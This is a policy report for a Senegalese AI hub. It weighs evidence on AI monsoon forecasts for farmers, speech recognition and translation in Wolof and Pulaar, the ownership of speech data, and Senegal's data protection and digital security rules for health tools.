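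In 2025 the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. Press reports had led farmers to expect early rain, but the AI forecasts predicted the pause. The forecasts beat the historical average by about 20% on a standard score that measures the gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. In a more typical year the gain was 5% to 10%.

Some forecasts came too late. The team divided the country into large squares, 28 of which received forecasts. In seven squares, the rains had started, by the researchers' definition, before the first message went out. Five others received one message a few days after the start. The accuracy scores leave out these late forecasts, which is fair for judging the model but overstates how useful the service was, since farmers can't act on a forecast that arrives late.

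It is less clear how much the messages helped. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026) reports that in surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting because of the forecast. It does not mention a comparison group, and some farmers may have told the interviewer what they thought the ministry wanted to hear.

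The programme did find an owner in the India Meteorological Department, the state weather agency. In May 2026 the department launched its own AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival for 3,196 local areas (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). It runs the forecast every Wednesday during the season, and a service run by a state agency is much more likely to last than one that depends on a university team.

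### What a forecast is worth

The strongest evidence that such forecasts help comes from an earlier trial of a different forecast. For *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) worked with five farmers in each of 250 villages in Telangana, India. They randomly assigned each village to receive a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon, an offer of crop insurance, or neither. The Potsdam Institute in Germany produced the forecast using a method from 2016.

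The forecast was for an average monsoon. This was good news for farmers who had expected late rain, and they clearly invested more in their farms. Farmers who had expected early rain got bad news and seem to have cut back. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2025), the team's earlier summary, reports a 22% cut in the land they cultivated. Across all farmers who received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%.

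The effect on farm profits is uncertain because floods hit many of the villages in July. The 7% rise is also fairly weak evidence. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time, and the trial covered one state in one season. Still, the evidence for most farm tools is weaker.

Others have overstated these results. The earlier summary reports extra savings of about $560 for the third of farmers who received bad news, but the later paper describes the savings estimates as imprecise. According to EPIC India, part of a University of Chicago energy institute, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives the figure as "up to $560" and describes the forecast as AI-based. The university's own Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative writes that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes". A hub that relied on that claim alone would expect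 far too much, because $560 was only a little more than 10% of those farmers' income.

The Innovation Commission's review, which the Gates Foundation also helped to fund, identifies six randomised trials of forecasts. Farmers changed their behaviour in five of them. The exception was a trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra, where the forecasts may have been lost among as many as a hundred messages a month. Four trials estimated gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. The West African studies are the most relevant to Senegal. Villages in Benin that received forecasts by text message spent less on labour and had higher yields, and farmers in Ghana used forecasts to choose days with light rain for planting and spreading fertiliser.

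India's programme cost roughly $1 million for 38 million farmers, or about $0.027 each. Senegal would pay more per farmer, because most of the money went on preparing the forecasts and testing the messages, which costs much the same for one million farmers as for 38 million. With a million farmers, paying for this work in full would cost Senegal about $0.84 each. That is still well below the smallest gain in the trials, and Senegal could reuse some of the Indian work.

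### Senegal's existing services

Senegal began building services like these long before it had an AI hub. The national weather agency, ANACIM, began making forecasts for farmers in 2009, according to *Scaling weather and climate services for agriculture in Senegal* (2021). It later trained selected farmers to pass the forecasts on, and 27 local working groups of people from different fields now help spread them.

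AICCRA reports that over 1.2 million farmers and others in the farm trade have "accessed" climate information or improved farming methods since 2021, four times its target of 300,000 by the end of 2023. The 2015 figure of 7.4 million counted potential listeners, so the lower number doesn't mean that Senegal's audience shrank. Access is a stricter measure, but it doesn't show how many people changed what they planted or harvested more.

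The programme's most useful achievement may be the way it divided the work among organisations that already existed:

| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| ANACIM | Weather and climate forecasts |
| ANCAR | Advice to farmers through the state's field agents |
| CERAAS | Crop research |
| Jokalante | A private company that provides digital tools |
| URAC | A network of community radio stations |

Two universities and 16 vocational centres now teach future farm advisers to use climate information, so the knowledge doesn't depend on one project's staff. A separate group of 14 institutions reached 78,000 herders through radio and voice messages in local languages, and AICCRA says this helped reduce animal losses during drought. Farmers preferred packages, such as improved millet seed with a rainfall forecast, which fits the point that advice is of little use without the means to follow it.

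AICCRA does not describe any part of these services as AI. They rely on conventional forecasts, rain gauges, field advisers, phone messages and radio. AI could improve the forecasts or answer farmers' questions. Either way, the hub would be adding to a working system, which is much easier than building one. AICCRA's *CIS impacts on farmer wellbeing in Senegal* calls the country's foundation among the strongest in West Africa, but also finds that farmers underuse the services, that access is unequal, and that staff struggle to explain probabilities. More accurate forecasts wouldn't solve any of these problems, and Indian-style forecasts, which give probabilities, could make the last one worse.

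The effect on harvests remains uncertain. *MELIA Results 2024* (Thiaw, Diouf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 427 farming households in six regions about their access to and use of the services. The sample is a reasonable size for measuring use, but if it split evenly into users and non-users, and yields varied as in the earlier illustration, the survey could reliably detect only a yield difference of about 14% or more, which is several times the effect of phone advice in Odisha.

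The hub could start cheaply by running AI weather models on Senegal's past rainy seasons and checking the forecasts against ANACIM's rainfall records. The Indian method was trained on 124 years of rainfall data, but Aitken and colleagues found that it lost little accuracy with fewer years. It may not work as well in the Sahel, and a test on past seasons would help show whether it does before any farmer relies on it.

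### AI tutors in schools

Senegal's hub may later add education, which its sister hubs already cover. Tools are easier to test in schools than on farms, because pupils can take the same test before and after using a tool, and drought doesn't affect their marks as it does harvests.

A trial of an AI tutor should compare it with the same lessons without AI, because extra practice and a teacher's attention can raise marks on their own. Researchers should also record how often pupils use the tutor and report results for weaker and stronger pupils separately, since the average can rise even as the gap between them widens. A second test some months later would show whether the gains last.

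Researchers usually report such gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' marks are spread. For example, if a tutor raised the marks of a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 by 0.25 standard deviations, that pupil would move up about ten places, provided the others' marks stayed the same.

### What the hub could claim, and when

The next rainy season starts around June 2027, so the hub's first anniversary that October will fall at about harvest time, too early for reliable yield figures. By the third anniversary, two harvests will be complete and a third under way, but if the hub spends 2027 adapting its tools, it will have only one full season of results.

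| Tool | Fair claim after one year | Fair claim after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic software | Staff use it, and experts find fewer errors | Patients recover more often, if the trial is large enough |
| Farm forecast | It was accurate for one season, and farmers changed their plans | It was accurate over several seasons, and farmers gained on average |
| Farm chatbot | Farmers understand the advice and follow some of it | Yields rose compared with similar villages |
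| School tutor | Test scores rose in the trial schools | The gains lasted and reached weaker pupils |

National figures can't support any of these claims. In February 2026, for example, the government and the World Bank (2026) announced a farm programme that aims for Senegal to grow 78% of its cereals itself by 2029, up from 48%. A good rainy season or the programme's investments could change that share more than any phone service.

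To claim anything about yields in 2029, the hub would have to choose its comparison villages before farmers plant, ideally by lottery. Radio forecasts complicate this because everyone within range can listen. The hub could leave those forecasts as they are and give only some villages the new voice messages or chatbot. This would measure what the AI tool adds to the service farmers already have, which the ministry would need to know before paying for the tool.

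## Making tools work in Wolof and other national languages

AI tools work best in English and fairly well in French, but most Senegalese speak another language at home. The hub would learn little from a trial of a farm chatbot that couldn't understand what farmers were saying.

### Who speaks and reads what

Wolof is the closest thing Senegal has to a common language. More than 80% of people speak it as a first or second language, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026). That is about 15 million of the country's 18.5 million people. But it is the first language of only about 40%, according to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026), a study from the telecoms company Orange. The study's total of 23 million Wolof speakers looks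 too high, since Senegal and the Gambia together have only about 21 million people. A service in Wolof would reach most of the country, but about 40% of people would be using their second language, and up to 20% couldn't use it at all.

Besides Wolof, the state recognises five main national languages. Pulaar, Serer and Mandinka each have more than a million speakers, and Diola and Soninke have fewer. Pulaar varies by region. The dominant dialect comes from Fouta Toro in the north, while people in Casamance, in the south, speak others. A tool that works in the north therefore needs a separate test in a southern town like Kolda.

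French is Senegal's official language, and until recently almost all schools taught only in French. Good counts of people who can read French are hard to find, but the literacy rate of about 42% reported by TRT Afrika is a rough upper limit. Even fewer people can write a national language correctly, because few learned its spelling at school. Some people who can't read French learned in Quranic schools to read Wolof or Pulaar in Ajami, a form of the Arabic script, but apps and websites mostly use the Latin alphabet.

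A chatbot that requires typing would therefore exclude more than half of the population, probably including many of the patients and farmers the hub wants to reach. Speech avoids the problem of reading and spelling, but people in cities mix a lot of French into their Wolof, often within one sentence, and they phone from noisy places.

### How a voice service works

Suppose a mother phones a health service and asks in Wolof what to give a child with a fever. A typical service goes through five steps:

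1. Speech recognition turns the sound of her voice into written Wolof.
2. Translation software turns the Wolof into French or English.
3. A language model writes an answer.
4. Translation software turns the answer into Wolof.
5. Speech synthesis reads it aloud.

A model that works directly in Wolof makes the second and fourth steps unnecessary.

Mistakes add up across the five steps. If each step preserves the meaning 95% of the time, all five do so only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 90% per step, it falls to 59%. This assumes that mistakes at different steps are unrelated. A real service may do better, because a language model can often guess a garbled word from the rest of the sentence. But it may also guess wrong and give a fluent answer to a question the mother didn't ask.

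Mistakes in the middle steps can be just as serious. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) cites a warning in the Goalkeepers report that a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters had broken as "thrown away water". A South African team building an HIV chatbot for girls and women found that language models didn't recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease in men, according to Cheney's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (2025).

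One solution is to use fewer steps. Mbaye and colleagues describe a 2026 model that matches a spoken Wolof question with French documents without first transcribing or translating the question. Its developers used 860 hours of Wolof speech. An older, simpler prototype for a telecoms company's customers identified the type of question a caller had asked and played a recorded message.

The hub could use the simpler design for health advice, with a few hundred answers that a doctor has checked and a nurse has recorded in each language. The service couldn't answer unusual questions, but a misheard word would usually lead to an irrelevant recording, which the caller can notice, rather than an invented dose.

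### Word error rate

Speech recognition software can replace a word with a wrong one, miss a word, or add one that nobody said. The word error rate is the number of these mistakes divided by the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (replaced + missed + added words) ÷ words spoken

A nurse might say "Jëlal ñetti garab bés bu nekk", which means roughly "take three tablets every day".

| Software's transcript | Mistakes | Word error rate | Effect on the patient |
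|---|---|---|---|
| Jëlal ñetti garab **bis** bu nekk | One word replaced by another spelling of "day" | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% | None |
| Jëlal **ñeenti** garab bés bu nekk | "Three" replaced by "four" | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% | One tablet too many every day |
| Jëlal **ñeenti** garab **bis** nekk | Two words replaced, one missed | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% | One tablet too many every day |

The first two transcripts have the same error rate, although the error in one is harmless and the error in the other could lead to someone being poisoned. The dangerous error is plausible because the Wolof words for three and four sound alike, and one of the main differences is the length of a vowel. Mbaye and colleagues describe several studies that tried to make software better at telling long Wolof vowels from short ones.

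Differences in spelling make the word error rate harder to interpret. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a study of two Cameroonian languages without a standard spelling, points out that it counts a correctly recognised word as wrong if the software spells it differently from the reference text. The same happens in Wolof, because few people follow its official spelling. Some researchers also report a character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. In the example, it would be about 3% for the harmless transcript and 7% for the first dangerous one, so it is still a poor guide to the danger.

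A hub should therefore also ask suppliers what share of numbers, medicine names, times and negatives the software gets right. The service could repeat the important details and ask the caller to confirm them before it answers.

### Speech recognition in Wolof and Pulaar

Published results for Wolof speech recognition range from almost perfect to useless. Mbaye and colleagues collected several results on FLEURS, a standard set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Whisper Large v3, an OpenAI model that many developers use as a starting point, got 97.4% of Wolof words wrong. Google's Gemini Flash 2 got 48.4% wrong, and Scribe v1, from the voice company ElevenLabs, got 40.7% wrong.

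The best general result comes from M-Kiriku, an open model trained by AI Hub Senegal, which co-organised the Kiriku Challenge. The training data was 150 hours of speech about farming, banking, city life and everyday matters. The model's reported error rates are 8.6% for Wolof, 19.8% for Serer and 24.5% for Pulaar. Mbaye and colleagues treat the Wolof figure as a FLEURS result, but FLEURS has no Serer recordings, so at least the Serer figure must come from another test. If that test used recordings similar to the training data, it would make M-Kiriku look better than it is. Someone should run all these systems on the same new recordings, which would take only a few days.

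The lowest error rates are for speech on a single subject. *WolBanking77* (2025) reports error rates of 0.59% to 4.63% for three existing models trained on four hours of Wolof banking questions. People disagree more than that on freer speech. In *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a collection of African speech from Google and its partners, two people checked some of the transcripts and differed on 4.8% of the characters. The banking test was therefore probably easy, with questions that closely resembled those in the training data. The result is still encouraging for the hub because it suggests that a few hours of recordings could be enough for a service that deals only with, say, malaria or fertiliser.

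The best independent evidence for Pulaar is a test of Fula, the wider language to which it belongs. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) used recordings of people describing pictures in their own words, which is closer to a phone call than reading aloud is. The best existing model got 52.7% of the words wrong. After extra training on similar recordings, the best of their own models still got 37.4% wrong.

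The extra training didn't help with every kind of speech. One model's error rate on sentences read aloud rose from 47.2% to 51.8%. A hub should therefore collect recordings from the setting where it plans to use the tool, such as farmers' phone calls or conversations in a health post.

Olufemi and colleagues also found that the smaller of two related models was slightly better at Fula than the larger one. On a single processor thread, the smaller model can transcribe speech about four times faster than people talk, and it needs 3.2 gigabytes of memory. The larger model needs 10.5 gigabytes and is too slow for a conversation on the same hardware. A health post with an unreliable internet connection could run the smaller model on an ordinary laptop.

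| Language | System | Speech tested | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | Whisper Large v3 | Read sentences | 97.4% |
| Wolof | Scribe v1 | Read sentences | 40.7% |
| Wolof | M-Kiriku | Unclear | 8.6% |
| Wolof | Three models with extra training | Banking questions | 0.59–4.63% |
| Pulaar | M-Kiriku | Unclear | 24.5% |
| Fula | Best existing model | Picture descriptions | 52.7% |
| Fula | Best model with extra training | Picture descriptions | 37.4% |

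Commercial speech recognition systems for well-resourced languages usually get 5% to 15% of words wrong, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026). Systems for Wolof may already be within that range, but those for Pulaar aren't. Mbaye and colleagues list no published speech recognition resources for Diola, Mandinka or Soninke. For Mandinka, developers could adapt a model built for Bambara, a closely related language spoken mainly in Mali, but the best Bambara model still gets 47.5% of words wrong.

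### Translation and language models

Researchers often score translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short runs of words match a human translation. The best reliable score that Mbaye and colleagues found for a French-to-Wolof system built in Senegal is 26.4. The system's developers trained it on 175,000 pairs of sentences. An earlier system looked better than it was because about 60% of its test sentences were also in its training data.

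Google Translate, which added Wolof in 2024, may be good enough for many everyday uses. Lecorvé and colleagues asked two native speakers to rate its translations of 50 sentences, and the ratings averaged 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof. But an average can hide serious mistakes. A system that translated nine sentences perfectly and got the tenth completely wrong would still average 4.6. For health advice, the hub should count dangerous translations instead of averaging the ratings.

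The Orange researchers also ran the best recent comparison of language models. They used 63 tasks, 35 of which included Wolof, and scored the models on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the maximum. Each cell below gives the score for understanding, then for writing.

| Model | English | French | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
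| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.27 |
| Qwen3-14B, before Orange's training | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, after Orange's training | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.36 / 0.31 |

Every model was clearly worse in Wolof, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain because the tasks were not identical in each language. GPT-5 was the best in English, but Gemini outperformed it in Wolof, so a hub shouldn't choose a model based on its English results.

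Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, was no better than chance at writing Wolof before Orange trained it further. Afterwards it was better than GPT-5. In a blind comparison by 12 Wolof speakers, all Orange employees, an even smaller version won 57% of the time, against 64% to 67% for the two Gemini models. Its Wolof was about as good as theirs. But the training also halved the 14B model's score for using other software correctly, mainly because the model tried to use it when there was no need. That would be a serious weakness in a tool that has to look up a patient's record.

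All the commercial models in the comparison date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. Similar results for the 2026 models don't seem to be public, so it is unclear how much of the Wolof gap remains. Some of it probably does, since Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly acknowledged in September 2026 that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular", ABC News reported.

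A good score in Wolof also doesn't show that a model can give medical advice in the language. Mbaye and colleagues describe AfrIFact, a test of fact-checking in ten African languages, including Wolof. In that test, the right documents were harder to retrieve for health than for news and culture. The hub could repeat the Rwandan study of health workers' questions, this time with spoken questions in Wolof and Pulaar, so that the test covers the whole service.

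### Who is building the data

Wolof is still a low-resource language, meaning there is little text or recorded speech for training AI. Orange could collect only 13 million tokens, or pieces of words, of ordinary Wolof text. AfriqueLLM, a project that trains models for African languages, required at least 90 million and so left Wolof out. Orange filled the gap mostly with exercises it machine-translated from English. These exercises teach a model Wolof grammar but little about how people in Senegal talk about illness or crops.

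Much of the work on Senegalese languages comes from small local groups. GalsenAI, a volunteer community with thousands of members, has recorded spoken commands in all six national languages and released a Wolof speech synthesiser. Soynade Research built Oolel, an open Wolof language model. Baamtu Technologies, one of the country's first AI companies, made a chatbot about high blood pressure, and LAfricaMobile sells speech recognition and synthesis. The Centre for Applied Linguistics in Dakar has its own French–Wolof translator, and its staff helped translate the banking questions.

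These groups often repeat each other's work. Mbaye and colleagues found that Senegalese teams had built several collections of French and Wolof sentences but had published none of them, so each new team has to build its own. The hub could fix this fairly cheaply by buying the right to publish one of the collections, or by making publication a condition of its grants.

Masakhane, a network of researchers across Africa, works more openly. It counts volunteers who label data, build models or check translations as contributors to the research. When the Gates Foundation and other funders pledged $10 million for African languages in February 2025, they were talking to Masakhane about it becoming a centre for this research. Zameer Brey of the foundation told Cheney that covering about 40 languages would cost $50 million over four years, or $1.25 million per language. At that rate, Senegal's six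 languages would cost $7.5 million, three-quarters of the $10 million in Senegal's agreement with the foundation, so the hub will have to rely on data collected by others.

### The partnership of September 2026

A larger effort began on 21 September 2026, five weeks before the hub's launch. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories to a joint commitment. They aim to let an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI serves poorly use it in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to build shared language data under open licences, measure progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect people's privacy and consent.

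Senegal's digital ministry signed the commitment, along with Kera Health Platforms, the company behind the Sura claims service. The other signatories include Masakhane, the Rwandan hub, Lagos Business School, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. GalsenAI, AI Hub Senegal, Orange and ARED, which works on schooling in national languages, are not signatories, although they do much of the work on Senegal's languages. The commitment is open to new members, and the ministry could easily invite these four.

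The announcement doesn't define what counts as being able to use AI in one's own language or say how much money each signatory will provide, and both matter for Senegal. The members will work out the governance over the coming year. ABC News reports that a secretariat will track each member's promises.

A target that counts people also favours widely spoken languages. The roughly 15 million Wolof speakers in Senegal are about 0.4% of the 3.4 billion, and the speakers of a language with a million speakers are only 0.03%. The partnership could meet its target without working on Serer or Diola. If the ministry wants all six national languages covered, it should ask for a separate target for each, such as a word error rate below 15% on phone calls by 2031.

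### Children who don't speak the language of the classroom

Many Senegalese children start primary school in a language they don't understand, according to the Yidan Prize's *Mamadou Amadou Ly*. They have to learn to read and speak French at the same time, and may seem slow when they can't follow the teacher. Mamadou Ly of ARED, who spoke about Senegalese children at the Goalkeepers event in Dakar, has worked on this problem for years.

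ARED (Associates in Research and Education for Development) helps schools in Senegal, Mauritania and the Gambia teach in both a language the children already know and the one they need to learn. Under the education ministry's bilingual reform, pupils gradually move from using both languages to French alone. In the Yidan Prize's *how bilingual instruction is boosting learning in Senegal*, Ly says evaluations show these children doing better in all subjects. The Gates Foundation's *How classrooms in Senegal are opening doors through bilingual education* puts the learning gains at 30% to 40%, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing the test and the comparison group.

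The government wants all primary schools to use the bilingual model by 2029. Mbaye and colleagues report that 7,325 of 11,181 already do, but that schools lack textbooks and trained teachers. AI could help by drafting reading material in six languages for teachers to correct. Allo Goor Gi, a Senegalese school assistant, already divides the work sensibly. Teachers write the content and inspectors approve it, according to allAfrica's *Allo Goor Gi, une IA avec des contenues pédagogiques certifiés* (2026).

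An AI tutor that works only in French would repeat the problem Ly describes, but speech recognition in Pulaar isn't yet accurate enough for a tutor that listens to children read aloud. With an error rate of 24.5%, it could mark about one word in four wrong even when a child had read perfectly. Software can do better when it is given the text in advance, but most speech recognition is less accurate with children's voices than with adults'.

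In July 2026 Ly said it was time to move from experiments to proven solutions (Ndongo, 2026, *Mamadou Amadou Ly*). He was talking about education, but the advice fits the hub well. Bilingual teaching has better evidence than any AI tutor in Senegal, so AI should support it rather than compete with it for money. Bilingual schools will also help AI in the long run, because children who learn to write their own language can later produce and check the text that models need.

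### Who owns a recorded voice

Speech data often comes from poor people, and the companies that gain most from it may be among the richest in the world. Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a non-profit that promotes the use of data for social causes, told Cheney that without trained AI specialists in Africa, large technology companies could become the main users of African language data. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, objects to companies taking language data from the internet without clear consent. Her platform lets communities share recordings on their own terms.

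The WAXAL project tried to answer such concerns by having African universities and organisations lead the collection and keep full ownership of the data. It also paid local experts to transcribe the recordings. But the partners released everything under a licence that lets anyone use the recordings, even commercially, as long as they give credit. The universities and organisations therefore gain recognition and experience, but no share of the profits from commercial use.

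Mbaye and colleagues report that the Wolof recordings and transcripts in WAXAL's first release didn't match, which made them unusable, and that GalsenAI repaired them. The volunteers could do this only because the data was open, but they were working unpaid on a product of one of the world's largest companies.

The opposite approach is to restrict the data and charge for it. This could bring in some money, but Senegal's bargaining position is weak because a large company can make its own recordings. Google is already paying for more than 150,000 hours of speech from across India. A start-up in Dakar can't afford that, so high fees would probably hurt local developers most. Non-commercial licences, like the one for Orange's Wolof models, cause a similar problem because a start-up can experiment with the models but can't build a business on them.

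A reasonable compromise would be to pay speakers and transcribers properly at the time of recording, then publish ordinary speech under an open licence. Recordings of patients should stay under the control of a Senegalese institution that follows data protection law, because a voice can identify someone. Mbaye and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use language tools for surveillance, so speakers should know about that risk before they agree to be recorded.

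Senegal should keep one more set of recordings private for testing, with a few hours of speech in each national language. This would prevent suppliers from inflating their scores by training their models on the test recordings. The hub could test every new voice tool on the same recordings and publish the results for each language.

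## Securing data, digital identity and legal permission

Suppose a woman goes to a public health post near Kolda with a fever, and the nurse uses decision support software like Penda's. By the time the nurse sees any advice, the patient's details may have passed through computers on two continents. The hub needs legal permission for this. Most of the rules come from the *Loi sur la protection des données à caractère personnel*, a data protection act of January 2008 that is much older than the software.

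### One patient's record

The nurse starts by typing Fatou's symptoms into the patient record. The act bans the processing of health data, with exceptions that include diagnosis and treatment supervised by a health professional bound by secrecy. The nurse can therefore record the fever without a signed form. But Fatou has a right to know who controls her data, what they will use it for, how long they will keep it and whether it will leave the country. A printed notice in French is little use to someone who can't read it, so the hub should make a short audio explanation in Pulaar.

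A supplier that wants to train its next model on Fatou's notes can't easily rely on the same exception, because the act forbids uses incompatible with the original purpose. The supplier would probably need her separate written consent. Health research requires authorisation from the regulator, so a hub that plans a trial should apply well before it recruits patients.

The software also has to find the right record for Fatou. A name and an approximate age could match several women in the district, and advice based on another woman's allergies could be worse than no advice. A national identity number would usually identify her record, but using it also requires the regulator's authorisation. The health post needs another way to find the record when she has left her card at home.

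The record will probably have to stay in Senegal. The digital minister, Samba Diouf, told deputies in August 2026 that state data should in principle remain on national territory (Diop, 2026, *Projet de loi N° 25/2026 sur la protection des infrastructures d’informations critiques*, a parliamentary committee report). The records of a public health post are presumably state data. The 2008 act also requires backups and a log of who read or entered which data, and when. In a small town the log may matter more than the server's location, because the person most likely to snoop on Fatou is someone who knows her.

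Next, the software sends the notes to a language model. If the model runs on a foreign company's computers, sending the notes is a transfer abroad, even if the company stores nothing. Penda removes the patient's identity first, which helps, but the act also protects people others could identify indirectly. If a village has only one schoolteacher with sickle-cell disease, her neighbours will recognise her even without her name.

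The act allows transfers to countries that protect privacy sufficiently, as long as the regulator is notified first, but it does not list those countries. For other countries, a patient's consent is enough only if the transfers are occasional and small, so it would not cover a tool that sends notes from every visit. The act also makes an exception for the public interest, but a ministry would take a risk by relying on it for a whole programme. It would be safer to ask the regulator to authorise regular transfers in return for guarantees, such as encryption and a contract that forbids the supplier to keep the notes.

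The hub would have to file a new application whenever it changed who receives the data or where the data is sent. Engineers can replace a foreign model with a better one in days, but the paperwork could take months.

Finally, the advice may be wrong. The act makes whoever decides why to collect the data responsible for protecting it, which here would probably be the health ministry, but it doesn't cover a wrong dose. A court would presumably apply ordinary negligence law and could look at the nurse, the ministry and the supplier. Software suppliers often limit their liability by contract, which could leave much of the blame with the nurse, who was supposed to check the advice. That would be unfair, since the studies in Nairobi and Kano found that health workers are poor at telling good AI advice from bad.

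Before the tool is used on any patient, the ministry could agree in writing to compensate anyone it injures and to recover the money from the supplier if the software was at fault. The ministry should also record the model's version, its advice and the nurse's decision for every visit. Otherwise nobody will be able to work out what went wrong.

### The regulator

The act created the Personal Data Protection Commission, known by its French initials as the CDP. It has 11 members, including judges, a lawyer, a human rights representative and three people the president chooses. They serve four-year terms, and the government can't dismiss them or give them instructions. One seat belongs to the head of the state's computing agency, which a company called Sénégal Numérique has since replaced. If Sénégal Numérique inherited the seat, its director should stay out of cases that involve the company's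 own servers.

allAfrica's *Données personnelles au pays* (2026) reports that the CDP dealt with 214 files between July and September 2026. It granted 75 authorisations, as many as applicants had requested, and refused four files, including one for facial recognition in a supermarket. The approvals included vehicle cameras that send data abroad for the fuel company Vivo Energy, so the CDP allows some transfers. It also worked on health data with the national AIDS council.

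The CDP has two months to decide on an authorisation and can extend that period once. If it doesn't answer in time, the request counts as approved under the act. This protects applicants from long delays, but an overloaded regulator could let a dangerous tool through by doing nothing. The CDP made five inspections in the quarter, and at that rate it would take 50 years to visit 1,000 clinics. Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the National Assembly's law committee, has called for more resources for Africa's data protection authorities, according to allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités* (2026).

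If an organisation ignores a formal warning, the CDP can withdraw its authorisation and fine it between 1 million and 100 million francs, or about $1,760 to $176,000. The maximum fine could bankrupt a start-up in Dakar but would matter little to a large foreign company. Losing the authorisation is probably the stronger threat to both.

### What is in force and what is only proposed

In January 2026 the government unveiled a draft to modernise the 2008 act, but the draft was still under development in mid-2026, according to Cherry's *Legal updates surrounding Senegal’s New Deal Technologique (NDT) Horizon 2034*, an article from the law firm DLA Piper Africa. The CDP was still applying the 2008 act in the autumn. The hub should therefore apply under the 2008 rules and expect to redo some of the work later.

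A separate law on digital security has got further. All 127 deputies who voted on 20 August 2026 supported it, according to Kossonou (2026) in *le parlement adopte à l’unanimité la nouvelle loi sur la sécurité numérique*. Officials already refer to it as law, but it is unclear whether the president has promulgated it, as he must before it takes effect.

The law would create substantial work for a hub's partners. Bassene's *Sécurité numérique* lists health among the critical sectors. The organisations concerned must appoint a security officer, monitor their networks constantly, plan how to keep services running and report any serious attack within 24 hours. The national cybersecurity authority can inspect them without warning, and private companies that work on critical systems need its approval. The government will keep the list of critical systems secret, so the public won't know whether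 the national patient record is on it.

The authority also has to write the standards for approving private cloud companies, according to allAfrica's *Sécurité numérique* (2026). Until it does, a start-up can't know exactly what it has to build. A decree will set the rules on where to host non-state data. Private clinics and companies such as Kera need that decree more than the law itself.

Senegal has no AI law, and no AI bill seems to be before parliament. Diouf told the committee that he had deliberately left AI out of the security law because the technology changes too quickly, and that technical standards would deal with it. In September 2026, deputies from Senegal, Benin and Burkina Faso discussed AI regulation at a workshop in Dakar. Aliou Sène, who chairs the Assembly's communication committee, said, "We must understand before we legislate" (allAfrica, *Des parlementaires africains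 réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Waiting is reasonable, but it leaves ministries to settle by contract who pays when an AI tool injures someone.

A health tool may also need permission as a medical device. In Europe and the United States, software that reads X-rays generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must show it is safe before selling it. A chatbot that gives general health information often doesn't count. Senegal's pharmaceutical regulator, the ARP, oversees health products under a 2023 law, but how the agency treats software is unclear. The hub should ask the ARP to confirm in writing whether each health tool needs this permission, because data protection approval doesn't show that a tool's advice is safe.

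| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection act of 2008 | In force | Authorisation for health research and for using identity numbers, limits on transfers abroad |
| Reform of the 2008 act | Draft, under development in mid-2026 | Probably stricter rules for sensitive data |
| Digital security law | Adopted in August 2026, promulgation unclear | State data in Senegal with exceptions, approved suppliers, quick reports of attacks |
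| Decree on hosting other data | Planned | Will affect where private clinics can keep records |
| AI law | No bill known | No special rules on who pays for mistakes |

### Foreign, open or small models

Some deputies wanted the security law to go further. They objected to hosting Senegalese personal data abroad and asked for "real digital autonomy", according to allAfrica's *L'hébergement des données personnelles au coeur de la plénière* (2026). Diouf also wants national control but accepts exceptions because Senegal depends on foreign technology. None of the strongest AI models, for example, is Senegalese.

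Keeping data in the country does not guarantee control over them. Under a 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, courts in the United States can order American companies to hand over data they store anywhere in the world. If an American company ran the server in Dakar, an American court might still be able to order it to hand over Fatou's record.

The hub has three main options. It can send notes to a foreign company's model over the internet. It can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on a server in Senegal. Or it can put a small model on a laptop or phone in the health post.

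| | Foreign model by internet | Open-weight model hosted in Senegal | Small model in the health post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Usually the best, though weaker in Wolof | Often somewhat lower, can improve with local training | Good enough for narrow tasks |
| Cost | A fee for each use | High fixed cost, low cost per use | Cheap to run, but every device needs care |
| Control | Supplier can change the price or withdraw the model | Hub decides when the model changes | Notes can stay in the building |
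| Without internet | Stops | Stops unless the health post has a private line | Keeps working |

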